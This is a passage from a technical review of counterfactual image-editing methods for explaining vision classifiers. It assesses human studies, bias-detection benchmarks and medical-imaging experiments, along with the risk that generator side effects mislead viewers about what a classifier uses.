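Only DiffEx and DiDAE could explain a commercial classifier that returns nothing but scores. DiffEx needs no training, but its search can take a lot of computation. Testing 100 features on 100 photographs takes 10,000 diffusion edits, whereas a trained StylEx generator redraws an image in a single pass. Kazimi argues that beam search scales better than StylEx's search, but that argument is based on the number of edits, not the time each one takes.

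For an unfamiliar classifier whose gradients are available, MaskDiME or CLEAR is probably the better starting point, because neither requires anyone to guess the feature. The change either one produces may combine a collar, a different background and a new ear shape. A text-guided editor could then add each of these to the original photograph separately, and the classifier's scores would show which ones matter.

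## Do people understand the features that are found?

An altered image explains a classifier only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested this with four kinds of question:

- Recognition: can people tell that two animations show the same attribute?
- Naming: do different people describe the attribute in the same words?
- Realism: can people tell an altered image from a real one?
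- Use: can people work out what the classifier relies on, predict its answers or notice its mistakes?

The tasks for recognition, naming and realism don't refer to the classifier, so someone could do all three perfectly without knowing there was one. Only tests of use measure whether people understand the classifier, and their results are much more mixed.

### Recognising an attribute

*Explaining in Style* requires attributes to be coherent and distinct. A coherent attribute makes the same visible change in every image. An attribute would not be coherent if changing it dilated the pupils of some cats and shortened the ears of others. Attributes are distinct if people can tell them apart.

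The StylEx team tested both requirements together on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants watched two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two other animations showed the same attribute. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The team tested the six leading attributes for each classifier, then repeated the test with six attributes that Wu and colleagues' ranking picked from an ordinary StyleGAN2.

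The last two columns of the table correct for guessing. If everyone either recognises an attribute or guesses, the share who recognise it is twice the score, minus 1.

| Classifier | StylEx score | Ranking score | StylEx, allowing for guessing | Ranking, allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.96 | 0.783 | 92% | 57% |
| Perceived age | 0.983 | 0.85 | 97% | 70% |
| Leaves | 0.916 | 0.91 | 83% | 82% |
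| Cats and dogs | 0.933 | 0.65 | 87% | 30% |

StylEx did much better than the ranking with cats and dogs, and clearly better with faces. The two did equally well with leaves, although the ranking's attributes had flipped the classifier's answer far less often. People can therefore recognise an attribute that hardly affects the classifier as easily as one that affects it a lot.

*Explaining in Style* does not report how many people took part. Its supplement shows four sample questions with ten answers each, and at least nine of the ten were right on each question. Ten people guessing would do that well on a given question only about 1% of the time. Ten answers are therefore enough to show that people recognise these particular attributes, but too few to rank attributes with similar scores.

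People can also do well on the task without identifying a single, distinct feature. If one control always added glasses and wrinkles together, people could easily match its animations, even though it mixes two features. Someone could also match two animations because both flicker around the mouth, without noticing how the mouth changes.

Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the test with 30 people, who scored 0.94 for gender and 0.978 for age. They took their animations from their rebuilt copy of Google's model and from Google's own website, so they confirmed that a new group recognises the same attributes. They did not test whether training StylEx again would produce attributes as easy to recognise.

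The other replication, by van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), is more relevant to that question because they trained their own models. They ran a study with 54 people and concluded that the attributes were distinct and that people could identify them "to a certain degree". Their images were much poorer than Google's, so the results are not directly comparable.

A high recognition score is a good reason to keep an attribute on the list people will look at, but it isn't evidence that they will interpret the attribute correctly.

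### Agreeing on a name

In the second StylEx study, a different group watched four animations of a single attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The team used only the face classifiers and the cat and dog classifier, because laypeople know faces and pets well and were more likely to choose similar words for them. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, the descriptions all had a word in common. This was true of fewer than half of the ranking's attributes.

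This is less impressive than it sounds, because each attribute in the supplement's examples has only five or six descriptions. The descriptions also agree more on which part of the picture changes than on how it changes. Six people all mentioned glasses, but some thought the glasses got smaller and others thought they got larger. The team's name for that attribute is adding or removing glasses. One person saw eyebrows go dark, while others saw a change in thickness. Descriptions of a cat's ears ranged from lengthening to pricking up.

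Some of these differences may arise because the animations move back and forth, so "thinner" and "thicker" can describe the same change. But darker eyebrows are not the same as thicker ones. If people agree only on the word "eyebrows", they have learned little more from the altered images than they would from a heatmap. They were also asked for a single change, so they had no reason to mention a second one.

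Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated this study too, with 30 new participants and a mix of Google's animations and their own. The table shows how many people used the most common words for each attribute.

| Classifier | Most common word | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | ear (90%) | right, become (6% each) |
| Cats and dogs | eye (73%) | pupil (16%) |
| Cats and dogs | mouth (73%) | open (30%) |
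| Faces | moustache (93%) | facial, hair (7% each) |
| Faces | eyebrow (90%) | thick (17%) |
| Faces | glass (90%) | size (13%) |
| Faces | eye (77%) | colour (47%) |
| Faces | mouth (70%) | open (40%) |
| Faces | bright (37%) | skin (30%) |
| Faces | tooth (30%) | lip (10%) |

Van de Geijn and colleagues conclude that for each attribute except skin colour, most people used the same word, but by their own figures teeth are also an exception. The pattern from the smaller study recurs, since 90% of people mentioned eyebrows but only 17% used a form of "thick".

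The result for skin colour matters most, because skin pigmentation was the leading attribute for perceived age. In their answers, people used "bright" slightly more often than "skin", and 27% used "light". It is unclear from these answers whether the attribute is skin tone or lighting, so the team seems to have named it with more certainty than the evidence allows.

An attribute is easier to discuss and check when people agree on a name for it. Names also help people follow an explanation, as in Kazimi's evaluation of DiffEx. But a name that everyone agrees on may describe only part of what changed. Checking this requires making the named change by some other means and seeing whether the classifier's score changes by a similar amount.

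Neither StylEx study included the retina, for which the supplement lists four attributes: exudates, cotton wool spots, haemorrhages and clustered exudates. Laypeople might well match the animations without knowing what the spots are. It would be useful to know whether they could tell exudates from clustered exudates, which sound like two versions of one attribute. A naming study would need ophthalmologists, and even they might not always find a word, since the expert panel in Lang and Cole-Lewis's study saw some changes it could not clearly describe.

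### Passing for a real photograph

The main tests on retinal images come from Ilanchezian and colleagues, who asked specialists whether the group's diffusion images looked real. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three images, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds per set. All three images showed the same class, so a generated image of an eye with retinopathy appeared beside two real ones. Each person judged 40 sets with a diffusion image and 40 with a sparse counterfactual.

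| Generated image | Who judged | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Everyone | 36.3% |
| Sparse | Ophthalmologists | 90.4% |
| Sparse | AI researchers | 80.6% |

Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the diffusion images runs from 31.7% to 41.1%. If people guessed whenever they didn't spot the generated image, they spotted about 4% of the diffusion images, or about 12% at the top of the interval. The same calculation gives 86% for the ophthalmologists on the sparse images.

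People found the "healthy" diffusion images easier to spot than the "diseased" ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model smooths the retina when it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them.

Three of the study's authors were among the participants. This could have biased the result in either direction, because authors know what flaws to look for but also have an interest in their images looking real. A clearer limitation is that the team used only images that the classifier had assigned to the target class with a probability above 50%, so the test left out the method's failures. All the images were also only 224 pixels wide, which removes fine detail that might have shown which ones were generated.

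OCT scans were harder to fake. Ophthalmologists did better than chance on all four classes, and they identified 66.7% of the scans that the method had altered to look normal. One likely reason is that the retinal thickness was still abnormal after editing.

Yet that flaw was informative, because it showed that the classifier did not need normal thickness. A generator that restored normal thickness would have produced more convincing pictures but hidden this fact. Realism can therefore conflict with explanation. An odd-looking picture that changes the classifier's output may be more useful for understanding the classifier than a perfect one, provided that the oddness comes from the classifier and not from the generator.

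Realism matters more for the other uses that Ilanchezian and colleagues propose, such as showing patients how their eyes might change or training doctors on rare cases. Realism alone is not enough even for these uses. For example, Kim and colleagues' generator produced convincing images of retinas, but they all looked healthy.

### Do doctors see the intended disease?

Ilanchezian and colleagues ran a second study to test whether the changes were medically meaningful. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs, half of each meant to be healthy and half to show retinopathy serious enough for referral to a specialist. If the added or removed lesions made no medical sense, the doctors should have done worse on the generated images. They graded 81% of the real images correctly and gave 78% of the generated ones the class that the team had aimed for.

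The two figures are close, but the study was too small to show that the true rates are also close. The odds of a correct grade for a generated image were 0.83 times those for a real one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.65. Given the 81% rate for real images, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 64% to 88% for generated images, so the study does not rule out a drop of 17 percentage points. One of the five graders was also an author.

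The 78% may also not apply to the method's typical output. Every generated image in the grading study had already been judged real by more than five participants in the realism study, which probably favoured images with believable lesions. On the other hand, a few of the real photographs showed severe cases, which are easier to grade, while none of the generated images did.

The article also states that most of the real photographs with retinopathy showed mild or moderate cases, but it defines mild retinopathy as normal. If some mild cases were among the ten that doctors were supposed to refer, a doctor who graded them correctly would have lost marks, and the 81% would be too low.

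*CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applied a method based on StylEx to chest X-ray classifiers. Radiologists from a university hospital helped judge whether the altered images were clinically relevant.

Radiologists' judgements of whether a generated change is relevant to a disease are useful if the purpose is to illustrate the disease. As a test of an explanation, they are flawed because a bad classifier can lower the score of a good explanation. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia by the marks of a portable X-ray machine. An accurate explanation would add or remove those marks, and radiologists would correctly call the change irrelevant to pneumonia. They would give a higher score to a generator that drew cloudy lungs instead, even though its images would hide the classifier's reliance on the marks.

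### Finding a classifier's biases

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of whether people can use these explanations. They criticise earlier studies for asking people only to recognise a smile in a series of pictures or match images to a concept. These tasks show that people can follow an explanation, but not that they have learned anything about the classifier. Sixt and colleagues instead tested whether explanations help people discover biases better than looking at images alongside the classifier's answers. This comparison matters because people often find biases without any explanation method. Twitter users, for instance, noticed that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

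#### Two invented animals

The team generated pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs points inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. Because the animals were invented, nobody had expectations about them, and people could become experts in minutes.

The position of the legs is a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.48 the animal is always Peeky, and above 0.52 it is always Stretchy. In between, the two are equally likely, so the classifier has a reason to look for other cues. The team planted two:

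- Colour helps in the ambiguous range, where Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue.
- Block shape goes with the class when the legs are clear, with cubes for Peeky and rounder blocks for Stretchy. In the ambiguous range it is random, so it adds nothing to what the legs already show.

The background and the animal's posture have no connection with the class.

Sixt and colleagues could change one feature at a time, so they measured what the trained classifier actually responded to:

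| Feature changed | Images whose predicted class flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending (posture) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit change explained by a straight-line relationship with the feature. It is close to 1 if moving the feature in one direction reliably favours one class, and close to 0 if the effect goes either way at random. By this measure, the classifier uses the legs, the colour and the shape.

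#### Three explanations

The main study had 240 participants, in three equal groups. Each group saw 50 images in a different arrangement.

The baseline group saw a grid of pictures sorted into five columns by logit, from "very certain for Peeky" to "very certain for Stretchy". A second group saw automatically discovered concepts, which are patterns in the network's internal responses, each with five example images in which the matching regions stood out.

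The remaining group saw counterfactual images from an invertible neural network, whose calculations can run backwards. Such a network turns an image x into a list of features z = φ(x), and can turn any list of features back into an image with φ⁻¹. The classifier's logit is

f(x) = w·z + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Adding a multiple of w to the features gives the altered image

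x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw),

and its logit is w·(z + αw) + b = f(x) + α(w·w). The team could therefore choose α to change the logit by any amount it wanted. Each row in the display showed one animal as it changed from one class towards the other.

This setting favours counterfactual images because the same network classifies and generates them, so there is no separate generator that might leave out a feature. But all the relevant features change together, as they do in GANalyze.

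#### What people found

Participants decided whether each of five features was relevant to the system, so guessing would give 50%. After the team removed people whose written answers suggested a serious misunderstanding, 192 were left:

| Feature (right answer) | Grid of images | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
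| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, participants did not do significantly better with the counterfactual images than with the plain grid (p = 0.44). With the concepts, they did worse than guessing. They expected a relevant feature to stand out completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, which doesn't show whether its colour or its shape is relevant.

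Counterfactual images raised the share of people who found the colour bias by 23 percentage points but lowered the share who correctly dismissed the background by 17, a difference that the averages hide. The team had not planned these comparisons in advance, and each only just reached significance. This trade-off may be a good one for an audit, because a false alarm about the background requires one further test, while an unnoticed bias remains in the classifier when it goes into use.

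Some people wrongly concluded that the background was relevant because the counterfactual images also changed its colour, though only about a tenth as much as the animal's. In this group, 29 people wrote that they saw no change in the background and 21 wrote that they did. Of those 21, 12 concluded that it was relevant. Small side effects can therefore mislead people even when the relevant changes are much larger, which is a risk for every method whose edits change more than they should.

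Those 12 people also had some reason for their answer. Changing the background moved the classifier's logit almost as much as changing the block shape did, and flipped 2.6% of its answers. Sixt and colleagues count the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. That is a sensible way to define a bias, but participants were only asked how relevant the feature was for the system.

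Many participants also reasoned as though a relevant feature had to decide every case. They saw both Stretchies and Peekies that were blue and concluded that colour played no part. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Better pictures alone may not correct this. It might help to tell people that a classifier can use a cue that is right only some of the time.

The participants were probably more careful than most users. They all had academic degrees, watched three tutorial videos and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The team had excluded 145 others, for example for failing a comprehension test twice. Less attentive users might do worse with any of the explanations. Sixt and colleagues expect a method that does poorly on their animals to do poorly on photographs with overlapping features too. Success with the animals would be weaker evidence of how a method does on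 real photographs, because those contain many more features that might matter.

People do not always act on a bias they know about. In the team's pilot studies, participants judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Researchers therefore can't rely on a single question to learn both what people have understood about a classifier and whether they would deploy it.

### Knowing when to trust a diagnosis

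*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradual exaggeration to medical images to support healthcare decisions. Whether altered images help with such decisions depends partly on who is looking at them.

*GANterfactual* tested people without medical expertise, using a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The altered images came from a CycleGAN whose training also took the classifier's decisions into account. The study compared these images with heatmaps from LIME, which imitates the classifier with a simpler model and highlights the regions that mattered most, and LRP, which traces the classifier's output back through the network. Participants who saw the altered images formed significantly better mental models of the classifier, were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the classifier more.

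Sixt and colleagues describe the task in this study as forward prediction, which means predicting the classifier's answer. Success at this task is good evidence of understanding, and more direct than a satisfaction rating. But the study's team chose pneumonia partly because it mostly appears as cloudiness in the lungs, which puts heatmaps at a disadvantage. Judging by the results with Peeky and Stretchy, a grid of X-rays sorted by the classifier's score would have been harder to beat than a heatmap.

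The gain in trust is harder to interpret. More trust is an improvement only if people place it in the right predictions.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested this with two radiologists and 240 positive predictions, half of them false. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with traditional heatmaps and once with an animation that morphed the X-ray into its counterfactual. Each time, they rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The animations came from Latent Shift, which compresses an image into a short code and uses the classifier's gradient to alter that code.

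A good explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. The radiologists were more confident in true positives with the animations than with the heatmaps, but their confidence in false positives, which a hospital would most want an explanation to lower, did not change significantly. They could therefore tell right from wrong predictions somewhat better on average, but only because they were surer of the right ones.

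Two radiologists are too few to represent the profession, and the study could have missed a real effect on the false positives. The interface for the counterfactuals also included a heatmap of the changed areas, so the study can't separate the benefit of the animation from that of the heatmap. Radiologists can also judge from an X-ray alone whether a patient is ill, so their confidence in a prediction reflects their own diagnosis as well as their understanding of the classifier.

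Developers are still proposing these methods before testing them on their intended users. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) aims to show clinicians how a classifier fails, but leaves the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

Researchers could start by asking clinicians for their opinion, but a harder test would follow Sixt and colleagues' design. Researchers could plant a shortcut in a chest X-ray classifier and count how many clinicians discover it with the altered images and how many with a plain grid of X-rays. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one more method with their grid would cost about £1,400 with lay participants, but radiologists' time would cost considerably more.

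## Do the images show what the classifier uses, or what the generator adds?

An altered image can mislead someone about the classifier even if they understand the image perfectly. When the generator changes a feature, such as the number of exudates, and the classifier's output changes, the usual conclusion that the classifier uses that feature follows only if nothing else in the image changed. Contrary to what people tend to assume, the pictures also may not show how much of the feature the classifier needs, and features missing from them may still matter to it.

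### Changes too faint to see

Some of the generator's side effects are visible in the images. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute many unintended changes to methods that ignore spurious correlations when generating images. Their method tries to leave spurious factors unchanged, which should make the images cleaner but could also hide a bias. If a classifier relies on a watermark, for example, the watermark should change in the generated image to show this reliance.

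Invisible side effects are worse, because a viewer can't discount them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose moving any one of them from black to full brightness would change a two-class classifier's logit by only 0.01. Shifting every value by one brightness level out of 255, each in the direction that raises the logit, would be invisible but would raise the logit by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. That is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%.

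A generator is supposed to prevent this by producing only natural-looking images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that realism is not enough, because a classifier's output can also jump erratically among realistic images. A search for the smallest change that flips the classification is likely to exploit one of those jumps.

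Weng, Pegios and colleagues saw something similar in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) when they tested FastDiME and other diffusion methods on faces. Most failures occurred because the classifier's prediction flipped too soon, and its gradients then stopped guiding the image. In one example, ACE was supposed to add a smile, but the result looked natural and had no noticeable smile.

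### What a 100% flip rate proves

StylEx may be especially prone to this problem because its generator receives the classifier's output and is trained to produce an image that gets the same output. Each style value is partly a multiple of that output, so one of them could come to control the class as a whole instead of a single feature. Changing that value might alter every feature associated with the disease at once, or add a faint pattern that only the classifier detects. This concern is based on StylEx's design, not on measurements.

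The best evidence that the images show what the classifier uses is that the leading retinal attributes had recognisable effects, such as adding exudates. The discriminator also penalises marks that look out of place. But one control could add both exudates and a faint pattern that affects the classifier, and the discriminator may miss the pattern if it is faint enough.

The 100% flip rate for retinas shows that adjusting up to ten controls together can change the classifier's answer in every image tested. The ordinary generator's rate was 0%, so the classifier-specific training must have supplied whatever was missing. This was plausibly mainly the lesions, but the flip rate would be the same if it were something else.

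Two tests would help:

- Researchers could measure how much of a style value's variation across photographs comes from the encoded image and how much from the classifier's answer. If nearly all of it comes from the answer, the style value is a class switch. They could try this on Google's published age model.
- Researchers could copy only the exudates from the altered retina into the unaltered one, and separately copy everything except the exudates. If only the second picture flips the answer, the exudates are not the reason.

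A class switch would not necessarily make the explanation wrong. If it only added exudates, the image would still fairly represent what the classifier responds to.

### Features that appear too early

Ilanchezian and colleagues criticize StylEx, saying its retinal images show features of the target class before the classifier changes its decision, but they give no measurements to support this.

Features that the generator adds before the classifier's output changes can still be ones the classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier's logit for disease starts at −4, each exudate adds 1, and the output is "diseased" when the logit is above 0. After two exudates the eye looks diseased to a viewer, but the output stays "healthy" until the fifth, even though every exudate raised the logit.

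The criticism would be serious if the logit stayed at −4 while the exudates appeared and then jumped when something else changed. Anyone with the trained models could check whether this happens by plotting the logit against the number of exudates.

Other methods keep adding to the image after the classifier's decision has changed. Weng and colleagues say that ACE only has to cross the decision boundary, whereas FastDiME pushes the probability of the target class as high as it can. On smiles, FastDiME changed the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 to 0.72 for two versions of ACE, and the smiles it produced tended to be more pronounced.

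Bender and colleagues argue for changing a feature clearly, even when a smaller change would be enough to alter the classifier's answer. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest sufficient change may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels, and a clear change to the mouth alone tells the viewer more. They also prefer a poor-quality image that reveals the right feature to a beautiful one that does not. *Looking in the mirror* cites a similar view, that faithfulness to the classifier should come before plausibility. Their position seems right, but viewers must then take the image as showing which feature matters, not how much of it is enough.

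### Features borrowed from a robust classifier

The diffusion method for retinal images aims to explain an ordinary classifier, but it uses an adversarially robust one to make lesions visible. Weng and colleagues think an explanation method should work on any classifier, so they consider robust classifiers mostly suitable for generating images.

Cone projection is meant to answer this objection by keeping each step within 30° of the ordinary classifier's gradient. But the part of the step taken from the robust classifier is at right angles to that gradient, so to a first approximation it has no effect on the ordinary classifier's score. Yet this is the part that makes the lesions visible. They were hardly noticeable when Ilanchezian and colleagues used the ordinary gradient alone.

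The lesions may still matter to the ordinary classifier. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the diffusion model redraws the image hundreds of times, so a lesion that starts as a slight darkening can become large enough to matter. The final images get high scores from the ordinary classifier. In one example, it classified the original photograph as healthy with a probability of 90% and the final image as diseased with a probability that rounds to 100%. However, the final image contains the effects of both v and r, so its score does not show how much each contributed.

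A cleaner test would be to guide the diffusion model with the robust classifier alone, then run the ordinary classifier on the resulting image. The ordinary classifier's gradient would not have influenced the image, so a high score would mean that this classifier responds to lesions of this kind. It would also be worth repeating the test with a second robust classifier, trained differently, because Ilanchezian and colleagues acknowledge that the features may depend on how they made the classifier robust.

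In SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), Bender and colleagues use a substitute that is closer to the original classifier. They train a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs, including those for blended and slightly distorted images. This training gives the second network smoother gradients. SCE follows those gradients but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. The second network could still miss a cue that the original uses only in rare cases.

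### Bleeding that never appeared

In advanced diabetic retinopathy, fragile new vessels can bleed into the vitreous, the clear gel that fills the eye, and the blood clouds part of the photograph. Ilanchezian and colleagues never saw this clouding in their altered images, even after they added more photographs of diseased eyes to the diffusion model's training data.

They give two possible reasons. The data contained few examples of bleeding into the vitreous, and those varied a great deal, so the diffusion model may not have learned to draw it. Or the classifiers may not have used it. The altered images look the same either way, but a hospital would want to know which reason is correct, because a classifier that ignores this bleeding could miss a serious condition.

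Researchers could use real photographs to test the classifier and the diffusion model separately. If the classifier gives high scores to eyes with this bleeding and few other visible lesions, it probably responds to the bleeding. To test the diffusion model, researchers could add noise to the same photographs and let the model remove it without guidance. A large cloud of blood covers enough pixels to survive the noise, so a model that has learned what such blood looks like should restore it.

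The classifier may also use the bleeding, and the diffusion model may be able to draw it, but the search may always find other changes that produce the target diagnosis more easily. The classifiers were trained on many examples of microaneurysms, haemorrhages within the retina and exudates, and Ilanchezian and colleagues think this is why the method tends to add those signs when generating a diseased eye. Each altered picture shows one set of changes that is enough to change the classifier's output, and other sets may also be enough.

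SCE deals with this by locking each change after making it. If the first picture removes a person's bow tie, the next has to leave the tie alone and change something else, such as a hat or the background. Bender and Morik report that SCE has difficulty producing more than two different pictures per photograph, because it blocks whole regions of the image. It would therefore have trouble with two cues in the same place, such as the colour and texture of one lesion.

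### Tests with a planted cue

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the classifier uses it, and see whether the method finds it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a successful example, in which the method altered a face to make the classifier answer "smiling". It left the mouth unchanged and strengthened a watermark, which suggests that the classifier has learned to detect the watermark.

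#### Several cues at once

Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, extended the GAN from *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* so that it has several controls, each of which can move the classifier's score. A further network, R, receives the image before and after a change and has to identify which control produced it. The extra loss is

L_r = CE(k, R(x, x̄_k)) + CE(k, R(x̄_k, x̃_k)),

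where x is the original, x̄_k is the image after a change with control k, x̃_k is the image after control k has changed it back, and CE (cross-entropy) is large when R picks the wrong control. Controls that do similar things are hard for R to tell apart, so training pushes them to differ.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers:

- The first labelled pictures of simple 3D shapes as "coloured correctly" if the object was red or the floor was cyan. One control made the object red and the other made the floor cyan.
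- A melanoma classifier learned from more than 2,600 computer-drawn skin images of 64 × 64 pixels. Asymmetry, jagged borders, mixed colours or a large diameter determined the label, but surgical markings appeared more often beside melanomas. DISSECT produced controls for asymmetry, borders and colour, and another for the markings.
- A smile classifier learned from photographs in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and every other person had dark hair and no fringe. One control mainly made the hair blond, and the other tried to add a fringe.

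As a comparison, the team gave Progressive Exaggeration several controls but no R. Its controls all converged on the same change. The table shows how often a separately trained network detected the right control from a pair of images:

| Classifier | Progressive Exaggeration with several controls | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 30.3% | 100% |
| Drawn skin images | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| Smiles | 15.2% | 96.1% |

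These numbers don't measure how often DISSECT recovered the planted cues, since two controls that made different but irrelevant changes would also be easy to tell apart. The evidence that it found the cues is a set of example pictures, which are convincing but don't show how often it would succeed with other cues or other training runs. Planting a cue in the data also doesn't ensure that the classifier uses it. The skin classifier could have reached a perfect score without the markings, since the lesion alone determined every label.

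#### Changing the suspected cue

Weng and colleagues used FastDiME to add or remove a suspected shortcut in an image and measured how much the classifier's answer changed, whereas the usual procedure changes an image until the answer flips. In one experiment, they trained three classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. In their training data, 100%, 75% and 50% of the patients with an enlarged heart, respectively, had a pacemaker. At 50%, having a pacemaker was unrelated to the diagnosis. They did the same with three other pairs of labels and shortcuts.

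The table gives the average change in the classifier's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 and ignoring its direction:

| Label | Shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The method ranked the three classifiers correctly every time. There is also independent evidence that the most biased classifiers used the shortcut. The most biased heart classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on X-rays with the same bias, but only 0.58 on a balanced set.

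There was no reason for the balanced heart classifier to use pacemakers, but the last column shows that its confidence changed by 0.12, nearly as much as the 75% classifier's. Much of this change probably comes from side effects of the editing. The direction of the change separates the two classifiers better. Removing pacemakers lowered the 75% classifier's confidence in an enlarged heart by 0.14 on average, while the balanced classifier's confidence rose by 0.01. Without a balanced classifier for comparison, someone could easily mistake the side effects of editing for evidence of a shortcut.

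FastDiME follows the gradients of a separate network that detects pacemakers, so it can't add a faint pattern tailored to the heart classifier. But if the generator has learned that pacemakers and enlarged hearts go together, it may still shrink the heart as it removes the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the pacemaker network only on patients with the disease and confined the changes to a small area. The method can only confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects and has labeled examples of.

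#### Squares and blond hair

Bender and Morik's 2026 benchmark has two tasks, each with a planted cue. In the first, the classifier has to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background. In the second, it has to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender. In both tasks, the cue matches the correct answer in 98% of the training images.

The squares classifier got 51.1% right on a test set where the background did not help predict the label. A classifier that used only the background would get 50%, so this one had learned almost nothing besides the background. The hair classifier got 74.3%, so it relied only partly on gender.

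The benchmark scores each method in two ways. A confirmed flip is an altered image that changes the answer of both the original classifier and an imitation of it, trained from scratch. The repair score comes from retraining. A "teacher", either a person or an automatic rule, picks out the altered images in which the real feature has not changed, and these go back into the training data with their original labels. The score is the share of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and 100% that the retraining closes:

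| Method | Squares: confirmed flips | Squares: repair | Hair: confirmed flips | Hair: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0% | 0% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| ACE | 0% | 0% | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| FastDiME | 6.5% | 8.8% | 12.0% | −5.6% |
| SCE | 36.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 17.5% | 82.6% | 42.0% | 20.4% |

The repair score is the closest measure here to a recovery rate, because retraining can work only if the altered images changed the planted cue. On squares, SCE and DiDAE clearly found the background, while the three older methods mostly failed. DiME, one of those three, flips the classifier's smile prediction on about 97% of celebrity portraits, so a high flip rate is a poor guide to whether a method will expose a bias.

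The results for hair are harder to interpret. The benchmark confirmed nearly all of SCE's flips, yet retraining closed less than a quarter of the gap. Perhaps many of SCE's images changed the hair itself. Hair is a legitimate feature, so those images would give retraining nothing to correct. The benchmark's check may also favour SCE slightly, since SCE builds its images with one imitation of the classifier and the benchmark checks them with another.

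#### A cue that nobody planted

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of DiDAE to search for unknown cues. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The method tries directions from a public list of 6,144 visual features and ranks the directions by verified flips. A verified flip is an altered image that changes the real classifier's answer and in which the intended feature has measurably changed.

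Rail tracks ranked high, with 40 verified flips. Graffiti also ranked high, and an earlier study had found it to be a spurious cue for freight cars. The pictures also showed that some of the features' automatic names were inaccurate. The feature called "tracks" was a central view along a receding track, and one called "bin" changed the body of the car.

One round of retraining to reduce the classifier's reliance on tracks raised its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, averaged over cars with and without tracks. This supports the claim that the classifier had relied on the tracks, but the improvement is small, and there is no deliberately planted cue to provide a known answer for comparison.

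### Checking a real classifier

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows which features the classifier uses, so a user has to test the explanation in other ways. One is to run the altered images through a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first. A faint pattern that exploits the first network's particular weights will probably not affect the second. But if adversarial patterns reflect real regularities in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, both networks may have learned them. If the two classifiers agree on the altered images, a hidden pattern is therefore less likely but still possible.

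Editing real photographs without the generator is more convincing, because the user controls what changes. To test the eyeliner finding, one could paint eyeliner onto photographs of bare eyes and see whether the score for low haemoglobin rises. Painting a similar mark elsewhere on the face would show whether the classifier responds to any dark line. Weng and colleagues mention studies that added surgical markings or coloured patches to skin images, and point out that a pacemaker is much harder to add or remove.

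To test whether a classifier relies on eyeliner, the user can train the same kind of network on data in which eyeliner is equally common at all haemoglobin levels, then show both networks the same altered images. A weaker response from the new network supports the explanation that the first network relies on eyeliner. If the new network responds just as strongly, something other than eyeliner is probably changing the score, but the new network might also have switched to another sign of sex, such as mascara, that the same images alter.

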